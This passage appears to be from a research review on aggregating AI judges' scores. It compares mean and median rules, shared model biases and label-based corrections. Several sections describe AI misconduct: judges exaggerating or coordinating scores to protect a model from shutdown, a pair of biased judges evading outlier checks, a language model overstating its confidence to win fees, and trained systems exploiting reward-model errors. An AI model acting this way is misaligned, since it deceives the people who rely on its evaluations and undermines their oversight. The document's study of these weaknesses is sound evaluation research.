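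Each judge in these scenarios worked alone, so it could produce any final score by reporting that score. Suppose instead that five judges assess a model that deserves 0.40 and needs 0.60 to avoid shutdown. If only one judge is protective and the other four report 0.40, the protective judge cannot save the model when the scores are averaged. It would have to report 0.40 + 5 × 0.20 = 1.40, but the highest possible report is 1, which raises the mean only to 0.52. The median stays at 0.40 whatever that judge reports.

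If three of the five assessors are protective, they can save the model under either rule. Under the median, each only has to report 0.60. Under the mean, each has to report 0.73 to offset the two honest scores, and the extra 0.13 is exaggeration in the strict sense. The experiments do not show whether models would exaggerate in this way.

### Overstating confidence to win work

The clearest way to detect a distortion is to tell the model the right answer first. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) does this for statements of confidence. In the game, an AI agent reports high or low confidence that it can do a user's task. The user then either pays the agent a fee to try or does the task herself, which takes more effort but always works. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. If the user does the task herself, she doesn't find out whether the agent would have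 succeeded.

Suppose success is worth 10 to the user, doing the task herself costs her 4 and the agent's fee is 1. Doing it herself leaves her with 6. Hiring an agent with success probability *p* leaves her with 10*p* − 1 on average, so she should hire it only if *p* is above 0.7. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.3 on hard ones, and only the agent can tell which kind a task is.

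If the user believed every report, the agent could claim high confidence on a hard task at no risk to its reputation. If it failed, the user would blame bad luck, because even an honest agent sometimes fails at an easy task. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is therefore never an equilibrium in the two-round version of the game.

A user can still benefit from the reports if enough agents are honest for other reasons. In the last round, every strategic agent reports high confidence. The user should then hire an agent that reports high confidence only if the following ratio is large enough:

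P(easy task) / P(hard task and strategic agent) ≥ (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.7) = 2

If 60% of tasks are easy and half of the agents are honest, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and she should hire. If every agent is strategic, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and she should do the task herself whatever the agent reports.

In the first round, an agent also has to consider its reputation, which can lead it to understate its confidence. An agent that expects to fail may prefer not to get the job, because the user would see it fail. The theory predicts that agents overstate their confidence if they care enough about the immediate fee, and understate it only if the user thinks that most agents are dishonest.

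Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and gave it the true probability that it would succeed at each task. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Ignorance and poor calibration can't explain this, because the model had been given the true probabilities. The distortion persisted on real tasks, where the model had to estimate its own accuracy, and the incentive made its reports less informative.

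The model did not always overstate its confidence where the theory predicts that an agent always should. Giving more weight to the immediate fee sharply increased its overstatement. The theory predicts this jump for an agent with a fragile reputation, but it also occurred when the model's reputation was secure. The researchers attribute these departures from the theory to the model underestimating both how likely the user was to hire it and how safe its reputation was. Better strategic reasoning might therefore make such a model less honest.

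They calculate that this way of reporting destroys 68% of the gains the user could have made from hiring the agent. A user who understood how the model reports could recover less than a third of that loss. The user can't recover the rest because the model sends the same report for easy and hard tasks. Similarly, when reports bunch at the end of a scale, a reader can no longer tell what each reporter saw.

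This is good evidence that a language model will misreport information it has when it gains by doing so. But the evidence comes from a game that gives the model a direct financial interest, which an AI judge scoring a stranger's essay doesn't have.

### Misreports when the rule rewards them

The confidence game always used the same rule. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* varied the rule, so it is the nearest available comparison for the choice between the mean and the median. In each trial, five AI agents submitted rankings of five jobs, high schools or nursery schools, and a fixed procedure allocated the places. All the agents were copies of GPT-5.2 or of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They knew one another's true preferences, which makes cheating as easy as possible. The researchers ran 100 trials of every combination of model, procedure, setting and preferences.

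Under the Boston procedure, schools permanently fill their places in the first round with applicants who ranked them first. A student who ranks a popular school first and is rejected may then find that the second choice is also full, so the student may do better by ranking the second choice first. *Deferred acceptance* removes this motive by keeping every offer provisional until the end. In *random serial dictatorship*, the students choose in a random order. EADA, mentioned earlier, adjusts deferred acceptance to give applicants better places, but it is not fully strategyproof.

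| Procedure | Can an applicant gain by misreporting? | Truthful reports, AI agents | Truthful reports, people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| EADA | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |

The figures for deferred acceptance and EADA come from sets of preferences that allow a gain under EADA. Theory predicts that participants will be more truthful under deferred acceptance than under EADA. The AI agents followed this prediction, but people did the reverse. The comparison for random serial dictatorship is rough because the instructions were different.

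Truthful reports were rarest under the Boston procedure, where misreporting often helped the misreporter. The misreports that backfired under EADA may have come from misunderstanding the procedure or from trying to be too clever, and the experiment could not show which.

Agents did not always report truthfully even when the rule was strategyproof. Under *top trading cycles*, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities, no applicant can gain by misreporting, yet Gemini's rate of truthful reporting was usually only 70% to 90%. The agents sometimes named the procedure and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts contained neither. Some of their honesty may therefore come from textbooks in their training data. The median is also a textbook case, so models may recognise that honesty is the best strategy there too, but they might not recognise this for an unusual rule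 designed for one panel.

### The missing comparison of mean and median

None of these studies compares language models' reports under a mean with their reports under a median. Following the student experiments on trimming, researchers could assign five models the targets 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.98, tell them which rule applies, and reward each one for a result close to its target. If the models exaggerated under the mean but reported their targets under the median, they would be responding to the incentive. If they reported extremes under both rules, the cause would more likely be habit or confusion, although some models could exaggerate under the median without changing the result.

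Such an experiment would show what models do with a target someone gives them. A second experiment would be needed to test whether ordinary AI judges have targets of their own. Researchers could ask judges only for accurate scores on the same work, and vary what they tell them about the other judges' scores and the rule for combining scores. A judge that simply reported its own assessment would submit the same score under a mean and a median. If it also learned from the other judges' scores, its score might move towards theirs, but a judge trying to control the result would move away from them under the mean.

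## Tests of mean and median on AI panels with a biased minority

Researchers have measured how much bad scores from AI judges affect the mean and the median. They replace some of a panel's real scores with bad ones and measure how far the combined score is from a reference score.

### The RoPoLL experiment

Panels of AI judges have mostly averaged their scores. Verga and colleagues did this on longer scales, and Acharya and colleagues note that related designs also average the scores, including some in which the judges first debate an answer. Acharya and colleagues' own method, RoPoLL, still uses a panel but replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores.

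A computer finds this point by repeated averaging. It starts from the ordinary mean, then gives each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current result and takes the weighted mean. It repeats the weighting and averaging until the result stops moving. A judge far from the others ends up with little weight. The calculation takes microseconds, while each judge takes seconds to score an answer.

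Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 openly available models with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their two main datasets have 1,000 answers each. In HelpSteer 2, trained human annotators scored answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, such as correctness and coherence. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as honesty. A low error on UltraFeedback therefore means agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

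The researchers formed four panels of three judges, because adding a fourth judge barely reduced the error. They then replaced each score with a bad one with a probability that they varied from 0% to 50%. The replacements were independent, so no judge was permanently corrupt, but some answers had bad scores from two or all three judges. The table shows results for HelpSteer 2. The error is the square root of the average squared difference from the reference scores (root mean square error).

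| Injected score | What it imitates | Error of the mean and the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 on every quality | A reply the parser cannot read | Within 0.3 of each other at every rate |
| The mirror image of the true score, such as 1 instead of 3 | A hostile judge | Within 0.3 of each other at every rate |
| 0 or 4 at random on each quality | A judge that confuses the qualities | About 1.45 and 1.18 at a rate of 30% |
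| Wildly varying numbers, mostly far off the scale | A parser that extracts nonsense | About 4,951 and 9.2 at a rate of 40% |

The off-scale numbers produced the largest gap, but both rules failed that test. On a scale from 0 to 4, an error of 9.2 is worse than giving every answer a 2. The figure of 4,951 has little meaning because the injected numbers came from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces values so extreme that a few of them determine the average. A parser that rejected numbers outside the scale would have prevented most of the damage under either rule.

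The random 0s and 4s are a better test because every injected score is a possible one. In this test, the geometric median's error was about 19% lower than the mean's for the same three judges, and it stayed lower at every corruption rate from 10% to 50%. The panel of three small models, with 38 billion parameters in total, also beat Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters and an error of 1.55. But that comparison favours the panel, because the researchers corrupted 30% of the large model's scores too, and a single judge has no other judges' scores to offset a bad one. They do not show that such a large model would fail so often.

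### When two of three judges fail

Acharya and colleagues note in a shorter version of the paper that, on a panel of three, the geometric median can resist one corrupt judge but not two. If each judge fails independently on 30% of answers, at least two fail on 21.6% of answers (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). On those answers, the damage depends on whether the bad scores agree.

Suppose an answer deserves a 2 on each of four qualities. One of three judges reports this correctly, and the other two give random 0s and 4s.

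| | Scores | Distance from the true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Honest judge | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| First corrupt judge | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Second corrupt judge | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 4 |
| Mean | 3.33, 2, 2, 0.67 | 1.89 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 2.83 |
| Geometric median | 2.85, 2, 2, 1.15 | 1.20 |

The coordinate-wise median treats each quality separately, so the corrupt judges outvote the honest judge on the first and last qualities, where they happen to agree. The geometric median considers all four qualities together, so the corrupt judges' disagreement on the other two makes their influence partly cancel out.

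This probably explains why the coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median when the injected scores were random 0s and 4s, but about as well with the other injected scores. Acharya and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which three good judges score near 2.5 on two qualities and one corrupt judge reports 0 and 5. But both medians stay close to the good judges' scores in that example, so it does not show an advantage for either.

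Injected zeros are always identical, which makes them more dangerous to a median. Suppose the true score is 3 and there are three judges, which fail independently. A working judge reports 3 and a failed judge reports 0. Each failed judge lowers the mean by 1 point. The median is correct if at most one judge fails, and 3 points too low otherwise.

| Failure rate per judge | Answers on which two or more fail | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
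|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.73 | 2.12 |

If *r* is the failure rate, the mean squared error is 3*r* + 6*r*² for the mean and 27*r*² − 18*r*³ for the median. The median is therefore more accurate when *r* is below 1/6, and the mean is more accurate above that. Real judges also make ordinary errors, which would move this threshold, but the calculation helps explain why the two rules performed similarly when the experiment injected zeros. Zeros clearly lower the average score of a good answer, although Acharya and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that such injections can leave the average unchanged.

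Parsers usually fail much less often than one time in six. In the experiment, they failed on an average of 0.6% of items in HelpSteer 2 and never in UltraFeedback. At such rates a median should do better than a mean, but the experiment does not test this directly because no run contains only real failures. The researchers dropped the unreadable replies from the uncorrupted runs and replaced them with injected scores in the others.

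The median handles a permanently corrupt minority better than occasional failures by every judge. If one judge in three always reports 0 and the other two are exact, a third of all scores are bad, but the median is still right on every answer. The mean is 1 point too low on every answer that deserves a 3.

Acharya and colleagues also prove a limit on the geometric median's error. If two of three judges are within a distance *d* of the true scores, the geometric median is within about 1.15*d* of the true scores, whatever scores the third judge gives. They extend this result to judges that fail at random, but the guarantee is very weak for small panels. For three judges that are each corrupt 30% of the time, the guaranteed probability that the limit holds is at most about 6%.

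### The cost of robustness with no corrupt judges

Without injected errors, using the geometric median instead of the mean raised the error by at most 6.4%, and typically by 0.9%. This is surprisingly little, since an ordinary median of three judges with independent, normally distributed errors would have an error about 16% larger than the mean's.

One likely reason is that the judges made many of the same errors, which remain under either rule. The gap between the rules was smaller on UltraFeedback, where the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.71, than on HelpSteer 2, where it was 0.49. But these correlations don't measure shared error alone, because accurate judges would also agree about which answers are good.

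In a control experiment, the researchers injected the reference score plus random noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.8. The mean did slightly better than either median, as theory predicts.

The error fell under all three rules as the researchers injected more of this noise, so the noisy copies of the reference score must have been more accurate than the judges they replaced. The control confirms that the geometric median's advantage comes from resisting systematically wrong scores, because the advantage disappears when the added errors are unbiased. The control does not show how often real judges are systematically wrong, or by how much.

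On UltraFeedback, three Claude models that Acharya and colleagues included for reference scored answers 0.5 to 0.8 points too low on truthfulness, while several smaller models, including Gemma-4B, scored them too high by a similar amount. These biases are about as large as a judge's ordinary errors, since even the most accurate judges had average errors of up to 0.75 points. With biases this small, a median moves almost as far as a mean. The injected scores were much further from the truth than the judges' own, which favours the median. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is a large test on failures that occur naturally.

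### How often the rule changes a score

*DLawBench*, the test of simulated legal consultations, used three judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and no injected errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the median and mean of the judges' scores for legal issues differed by more than 0.05 in 51% of cases.

For three scores in order, *a*, *b* and *c*, the difference is

mean − median = ((*c* − *b*) − (*b* − *a*)) / 3

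The mean and median therefore differ by more than 0.05 exactly when the outer two scores' distances from the middle score differ by more than 0.15. With scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, for example, the distances are 0.3 and 0.1, and the mean is about 0.07 below the median. If the distances are equal, the mean and median are the same, however much the judges disagree.

This comparison shows how often the choice of rule matters. To find out which rule is right, researchers would have to compare the results of both with expert scores for the same memos.

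The rule can also affect the ranking, because 8 of the 26 models share a developer with a judge and so get the mean of two scores instead of the median of three. Suppose the three judges would give a memo 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The median is 0.6, but if one of the judges that gave 0.6 has to withdraw, the memo's score drops to 0.45.

The top five models in the ranking all come from the judges' developers, so two judges scored each of them. The fifth, Claude Opus 4.7, has a legal reasoning score of 0.440, and the sixth, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, has 0.435 from a panel of three. A small systematic difference between the rules could reverse their order. But differences that are positive as often as negative will mostly cancel out over hundreds of cases.

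### A five-judge median and its guarantee

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) uses the median of five models' scores to judge whether medical answers could cause harm. The models scored 2,849 answers from 0 to 1 for each of seven kinds of harm, such as false information and loss of privacy. The system labels an answer "critical" if the median for any kind of harm is 0.4 or more. It labeled 13.4% of answers to questions about clinical cases from US medical exams critical, compared with 2.9% of answers to questions about research abstracts.

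The judges had strong and very different biases even without any injection. Gemma3-27B's scores for social harm averaged 2.08 times the panel's mean, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for false information averaged 0.40 times the panel's mean. In about 48% of the sets of five scores, a single judge was furthest from the median, by more than 0.05.

A median limits the effect of such outliers, but a biased judge can still influence it if that judge's scores are often in the middle. Ministral-14B, which wrote all the answers, was also one of the five judges. It was the most lenient, but its score matched the median 70.6% of the time. The design cannot show how much of this leniency came from favouring its own answers.

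Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa claim that if at most two judges are adversarial or unreliable, the result equals the median of the other three, so two bad judges cannot corrupt the verdict. This is wrong. Suppose the honest scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two corrupt judges both report 1.0. In order, the scores are

0.1, 0.2, **0.5**, 1.0, 1.0

The median of all the scores is 0.5, while the median of the honest scores is 0.2. Since the threshold is 0.4, the corrupt judges have also changed the verdict to "critical".

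With two corrupt judges out of five, the median is only guaranteed to stay between the lowest and highest honest scores. It equals the honest median if the corrupt scores are on opposite sides of it, or if the honest judges all agree. If all three honest scores are on the same side of the 0.4 threshold, the corrupt judges cannot change whether the median reaches it, but they can if the honest scores are split.

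Such splits matter more in this system because one kind of harm is enough for a critical verdict. A corrupt pair that wants to flag an answer therefore has seven chances to find an honest judge with a score of 0.4 or more. Under the judges' instructions, scores between 0.2 and 0.5 are acceptable, so the honest judge may have meant to report only a minor concern.

One of the study's examples shows how two corrupt judges could block a verdict instead. The question describes a girl who has returned from Indonesia with a fever, a rash and abdominal pain, and the answer names the bacterium that causes typhoid. The five scores for false information were 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70, so the median was 0.60 and the verdict was critical. If the judge that gave 0.70 and one of those that gave 0.60 had reported 0, the median would have been 0.30 and the answer would have passed.

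Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that the case is a textbook description of typhoid and that the verdict against the answer may be a false alarm. If so, four of the five judges made a similar mistake, and neither the median of 0.60 nor the mean of 0.54 corrects it. The study has no physicians' labels, so it cannot show whether the median makes the verdicts more accurate.

### Two biased judges that know the rule

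The main limit of the RoPoLL experiment is that it injects the same errors, generated by a fixed procedure, whether the panel uses a mean or a median. A judge with a stake in the result could instead choose its report to suit the rule.

Suppose three honest judges report 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, and two biased judges both want a final score of 0.80. The table shows the result if the biased judges submit the same report.

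| Report of each biased judge | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.74 | 0.716 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Under the mean, each of the pair should report (5 × 0.80 − 2.10) / 2 = 0.95, where 2.10 is the sum of the honest reports. This brings the mean to 0.80.

Under the median, the pair cannot push the result above 0.74, the highest honest report, and any report of 0.74 or more has the same effect. To get a result within the honest range, such as 0.72, they can both report 0.72. So reporting their shared target is always a best strategy, as it is for a single judge.

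Tests with fixed errors therefore understate the mean's weakness when biases are modest, and can make the mean look as safe as the median. If an experimenter adds 0.10 to the scores of two judges that would otherwise report 0.70, both rules give 0.74. But if those judges know the rule and want a result of 0.80, they can get it under the mean but not under the median.

Fixed errors also make corruption look easier to detect than it may be. Under the median, the pair can cause the largest possible shift by reporting 0.74, a score an honest judge also reported, so an outlier check would not flag them. The same two reports would raise the mean by only 0.016. To raise it to 0.80, the pair would have to submit reports far above all the others.

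Biased judges can also work together, whereas the errors in the experiment were independent. If two corrupt judges each give a random 0 or 1 on a single scale, their scores are opposite half the time, which leaves the median at 0.70. Two judges with the same target never cancel each other out.

Such a pair could also misreport only selected scores. Suppose the pass mark is 0.72 and the pair scores 990 of 1,000 answers honestly, but reports 0.74 for ten answers like the one in the example. Those ten answers pass instead of failing. The average score over all 1,000 rises by only 0.0004, so the change would be barely visible in an experiment that measures only the average error.

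A parsing failure can give the pair much more power. If they want a result of 0.30, they can normally lower the median only to 0.66, the lowest honest report. But if the parser can't read that honest judge's reply and records a 0, the reports become 0, 0.30, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.74, and the median is 0.30. The pair doesn't have to know about the failure, because reporting 0.30 is their best strategy either way. A panel designed to withstand two corrupt judges therefore needs to handle unreadable replies separately, for example by asking the judge again.

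These calculations apply to a single score. When RoPoLL combines scores for several qualities, a biased judge can sometimes gain by reporting something other than its target, because this changes the direction in which its report pulls the geometric median. None of the four kinds of injected error was designed to exploit this, so the experiment does not measure how much a judge that understood the geometric median could gain.

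## Biases that AI models share and ways to correct them

AI models often err in the same direction. When most of a panel does so, neither the mean nor the median of its scores corrects the error. Correcting it requires information from outside the panel, usually scores from people.

### A panel that under-marks whatever the rule

In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), models from three developers marked 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Staff had already marked them out of 100 for the students' degrees. The researchers used 153 assignments to choose prompts and fit corrections, and tested the models on the other 608. The table gives the average machine mark minus the average human mark.

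| | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −4.2 | −3.4 | −3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.1 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Mean | −2.7 | −2.7 | −2.5 |
| Median | −2.5 | −2.7 | −2.5 |
| Mean weighted by past accuracy | −2.5 | −2.7 | −2.3 |
| Mark the models jointly thought most likely | −2.4 | −2.9 | −2.2 |

Every rule for combining the three models' marks produced marks that were too low at every university. The choice of rule hardly mattered because all three models were too strict. Gemini's marks alone were closer to the human average than those from any combination.

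Errors in both directions were larger than these averages. The machine marks were 11.6 points too high for work that staff had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for First-class work (70 and above). When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the machine marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points.

Chance in the human marks explains part of this compression, since some work got a very high mark because it happened to get a generous marker. Earlier studies found correlations between two human markers of 0.47 to 0.93. Even at 0.47, work that human markers placed 10 points apart would differ by 4.7 points on average if a perfect marker graded it, which is well above 3 points.

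All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. After allowing for the human mark, Corsi and colleagues found correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 between the errors of any two models. These figures may overstate the shared error, because when the models detect a merit that the human marker missed, their marks will also differ from the human mark in the same direction. But random human error cannot explain why the models were too strict on average.

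A correlation this high leaves a larger panel little to gain. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, the mean of *n* judges is only as precise as the mean of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.75, three judges are worth 1.2 independent ones and 14 are worth 1.3. No panel, however large, is worth more than 1.33.

Agreement between the models did not indicate accuracy either. The models agreed most at Manchester Met, where their marks were furthest from the human ones.

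### Similar errors on headlines and program feedback

Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, compared the errors of 18 language models with those of people. Both groups judged whether news headlines were genuine. Half of the headlines were altered versions that swapped one demographic group for another, such as men for women. For each pair of judges, the researchers calculated

*Q* = (both right × both wrong − only first right × only second right) / (both right × both wrong + only first right × only second right)

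where each term is a number of headlines. *Q* is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if one judge's errors are all among the other's. The average was 0.39 for pairs of people and 0.86 for pairs of models. For two judges that are each right about 60 headlines out of 100, independence means that both are wrong about 16. At the human average both are wrong about 21, and at the models' average about 29.

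Averaging therefore helped the models less. In groups of eight, it raised accuracy from 55% to 61.1% for people and from 61% to 65.2% for models.

Averaging also left the models' biases in place. All 18 models rated genuine headlines as more likely when they favoured white people over African Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.24 for both single models and groups of eight. On altered headlines about gender, only a minority of individual models had a statistically significant bias, but their average did, because averaging reduced the noise but not the bias.

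Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check AI-written comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 models. If each model had independently missed three quarters of the invalid comments, only about 2% would have got past all 14.

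### Where the shared biases come from

One likely source of shared biases is the text models learn from. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, had GPT-5-mini rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies from 1 to 5. The prompt told the model to give a 1 to the worst fifth. It gave a 1 to only 0.2% of the executives, and to 0.8% when it rated five at a time. This is clear evidence of leniency, because a fifth of the executives must be in the worst fifth, even though nobody knows exactly which ones.

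Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this leniency from writing about business leaders, which tends to be positive, with few harsh verdicts. They did not test this explanation, and they studied only one model. If it is correct, many other developers' models probably show the same leniency, because they learn from similar text.

The leniency mostly disappeared when the model had facts to base its ratings on. In another test, it rated people who had typed out words from hard-to-read images. It saw one page of each person's results, along with the average and spread for the whole group. When the prompt asked for ratings in fifths, the model showed no leniency. A model may follow patterns in its training text mainly when it has no clear standard.

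The direction of a shared bias also depends on the task. Models were lenient towards executives and program comments but strict with essays, so a designer can't correct every panel by lowering its scores.

The models may also favor the same writing styles. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of the students' writing, including vocabulary and sentence structure. The models' combined mark correlated significantly with 20 of them, and the human mark with only five. However, a combined mark contains less random noise than a single one, which makes weak correlations easier to detect. At Nottingham, the models' correlations were stronger than the human ones for just 14 of the 33 features.

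Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared how 151 people and a panel of three AI judges rated the verbosity of 25 models. The AI ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. Much of this gap may come from noise in the human ratings, which were so unreliable that their correlation with anything could hardly exceed 0.55. Correcting for this raises the human correlation to about 0.79.

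Judges can also come to share an error by seeing the same opinions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers with and without seeing other responses to the question. The extra responses changed the ratings, but not in the same direction for every judge. The judges saw other answers rather than each other's scores, so the experiment does not show how much judges copy one another.

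Even moderate copying would make the judges' mean score much less precise. Suppose one of five judges scores first and the other four each move halfway from their own assessment to that score. The first judge's assessment then has 60% of the weight in the mean, and the others have 10% each. If the judges' original errors were independent, the mean would be only as precise as that of 2.5 independent judges.

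### Why training against a combined reward makes it worse

When the combined score serves as a reward, training pushes the model towards whatever the whole panel overrates. Suppose the quality of answers has a variance of 1, the panel's shared error has a variance of 0.5 and each judge's own error has a variance of 1. If all of these are independent and normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

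1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1/*k*)

for the mean of *k* judges. This is 40% with one judge, 59% with five and 67% with any number. Adding judges removes their separate errors and leaves the shared one, so a third of the apparent gain is always false.

The share of a score that comes from the judges' shared biases can grow during training. If every judge scores longer answers slightly higher, then once an answer is correct, further training will mostly make it longer.

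Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested combinations of five reward models on two summarising tasks and one task that involved answering users. The models in some combinations had separate general training (pretraining), while those in others shared it and differed only in random details of their later training on preferences.

Combining reward models improved the choice of summaries, and it helped more when the models were pretrained separately. When researchers picked the highest-scoring of many summaries of online posts, their pick beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time with one reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. Averaging the models' scores usually worked at least as well as taking the median or using more cautious rules.

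But the trained systems exploited errors that all five models shared. The share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original. When the systems were rewarded for factual consistency, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid factual mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can disagree about answers like the ones they were trained on and still make the same mistake about very different ones. Training moves a system towards these unfamiliar answers, where disagreement between the models no longer signals a mistake. Evaluation can miss the problem too. One evaluator had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, and an evaluator without that data found more cases where training had made answers worse.

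The problem does not appear to have gone away. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models in 2026, and all five preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant ones.

### What corrections gain and how many labels they need

Designers can correct shared biases if they have some reliable labels. For example, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from labelled answers how to combine ten judges' scores. The table compares this method with corrections from the studies above.

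| Correction | Labels | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to Claude's marks (Corsi and colleagues) | 153 human marks | Average error in points | 7.39 | 6.71 |
| Veto by 4 of 14 judges (Jain and colleagues) | About 6,000 human-checked comments | Error in the share of valid comments | 4.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Regression on 14 judges (Jain and colleagues) | About 5,000 human-checked comments | Error in the share of valid comments | 4.8 points | 1.2 points |
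| Fitted curve for each of ten judges (Sprejer and colleagues) | 1,600 simulated labels | Share of variation explained | 0.498 | 0.575 |
| Weights by topic, models only (Abels and Lenaerts) | Headlines with known answers | Accuracy | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| Weights by topic, models and people (Abels and Lenaerts) | The same, plus human ratings of every headline | Accuracy | 64.1% | 77.7% |

For the veto and the regression, the "without" figure is that of a simple majority vote.

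Adding a constant to every mark is the simplest correction. Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks. A similar correction reduced the average error by about 0.37 points for GPT-5.4 and the weighted mean. It made no reliable difference for Gemini, which had little bias on average.

Shifting every mark by a constant does not undo the compression of the marks. The researchers tried stretching the models' marks to match the spread of the human ones, but this also enlarged the models' mistakes about individual assignments. Doubling the spread, for example, turns a 5-point mistake into a 10-point one. Claude's average error rose to 7.58, higher than with no correction.

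A correction based on staff marks from one university may not work at another. Among assignments that staff had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge.

### The minority veto and the regression

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of a model's comments is valid. Their AI judges accepted too many invalid comments, so they used a veto rule that rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges label it invalid.

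The veto produces a good estimate partly because its mistakes largely cancel. It accepts 95.5% of valid comments and rejects 30.9% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 comments, of which 925 are valid, it wrongly rejects about 42 and wrongly accepts about 52. It therefore estimates that 93.5% are valid, one percentage point above the true 92.5%. But only about 23 of the roughly 65 comments it rejects are invalid. The veto is much better for estimating a model's overall quality than for judging a single comment, and using it as a reward would penalize many valid comments.

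The regression corrects the estimate directly. Suppose a judge accepts a share *A* of valid comments and catches a share *C* of invalid ones. If a model's true share of valid comments is *g*, the judge will accept

*P* = *gA* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *C*)

of them. Solving for *g* gives

*g* = (*P* − 1 + *C*) / (*A* + *C* − 1)

With *A* = 0.97, *C* = 0.25 and a true share of 0.90, the judge accepts 94.8% of the comments, and the formula recovers 0.90. The actual method fits the values for all judges and models at once and uses human labels to keep them close to the truth.

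The regression needs some labels, because without any it was off by up to 15.8 points, worse than a majority vote. Labels for one model's comments, around 1,000 in all, were enough for it to match the veto. Labelling the comments of five of the six models took about 200 hours.

The figures of 1.2 and 2.8 points are not fully comparable. The 2.8 is the veto's largest error across six models, while the 1.2 is an average of single errors, because fitting uses five models and leaves only one for each test. But Jain and colleagues chose the veto's threshold of four using the same six models on which they report its error, which favors the veto.

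The formula is also sensitive to small changes in the judges. In the example, the denominator is 0.22, so an error of 0.01 in *P* becomes an error of about 0.045 in *g*. The method assumes that judges are equally reliable for every model they check, including new ones.

### Learned combinations and hidden causes

Sprejer and colleagues fit a separate curve to each judge's scores and add up the results. A curve can undo a judge's habit of scoring too high or avoiding the ends of the scale. When the researchers distorted some judges' scores, the share of variation that the plain mean explained fell by up to 40%, while the share that the fitted combinations explained stayed fairly stable. In the undistorted test, shifting and stretching the plain mean raised this share from 0.498 to 0.544, which was over half of the gain from the fitted combinations.

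The labels in that study came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a student and a professor. If this model shares a bias with the judges, the fitted combination will keep the bias and may strengthen it. Bad labels did more harm than bad judges did, and the share of variation explained fell below 0.40 when half of the simulated raters avoided the ends of the scale.

Even without a fitted curve, learned weights can sometimes remove a bias that all the judges share. Suppose judge A overrates long answers by 0.30 and judge B by 0.10. Any average of the two with positive weights overrates long answers by at least 0.10, but 1.5 × B − 0.5 × A overrates them by 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. However, this combination increases random error. If the two judges' errors are independent and have equal variance, it has five times the variance of their mean.

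A method called CARE models the hidden common causes of judges' errors. Models of this kind treat each score as a mixture of the answer's quality, one or more hidden influences such as length, and the judge's own error. They infer these influences from how scores rise and fall together. But quality also makes scores rise and fall together, so the scores alone may not be enough to distinguish quality from bias. A constant bias, such as every judge being 0.05 too strict, doesn't affect these patterns at all. Solving either problem requires labels or an assumption about what the bias looks like.

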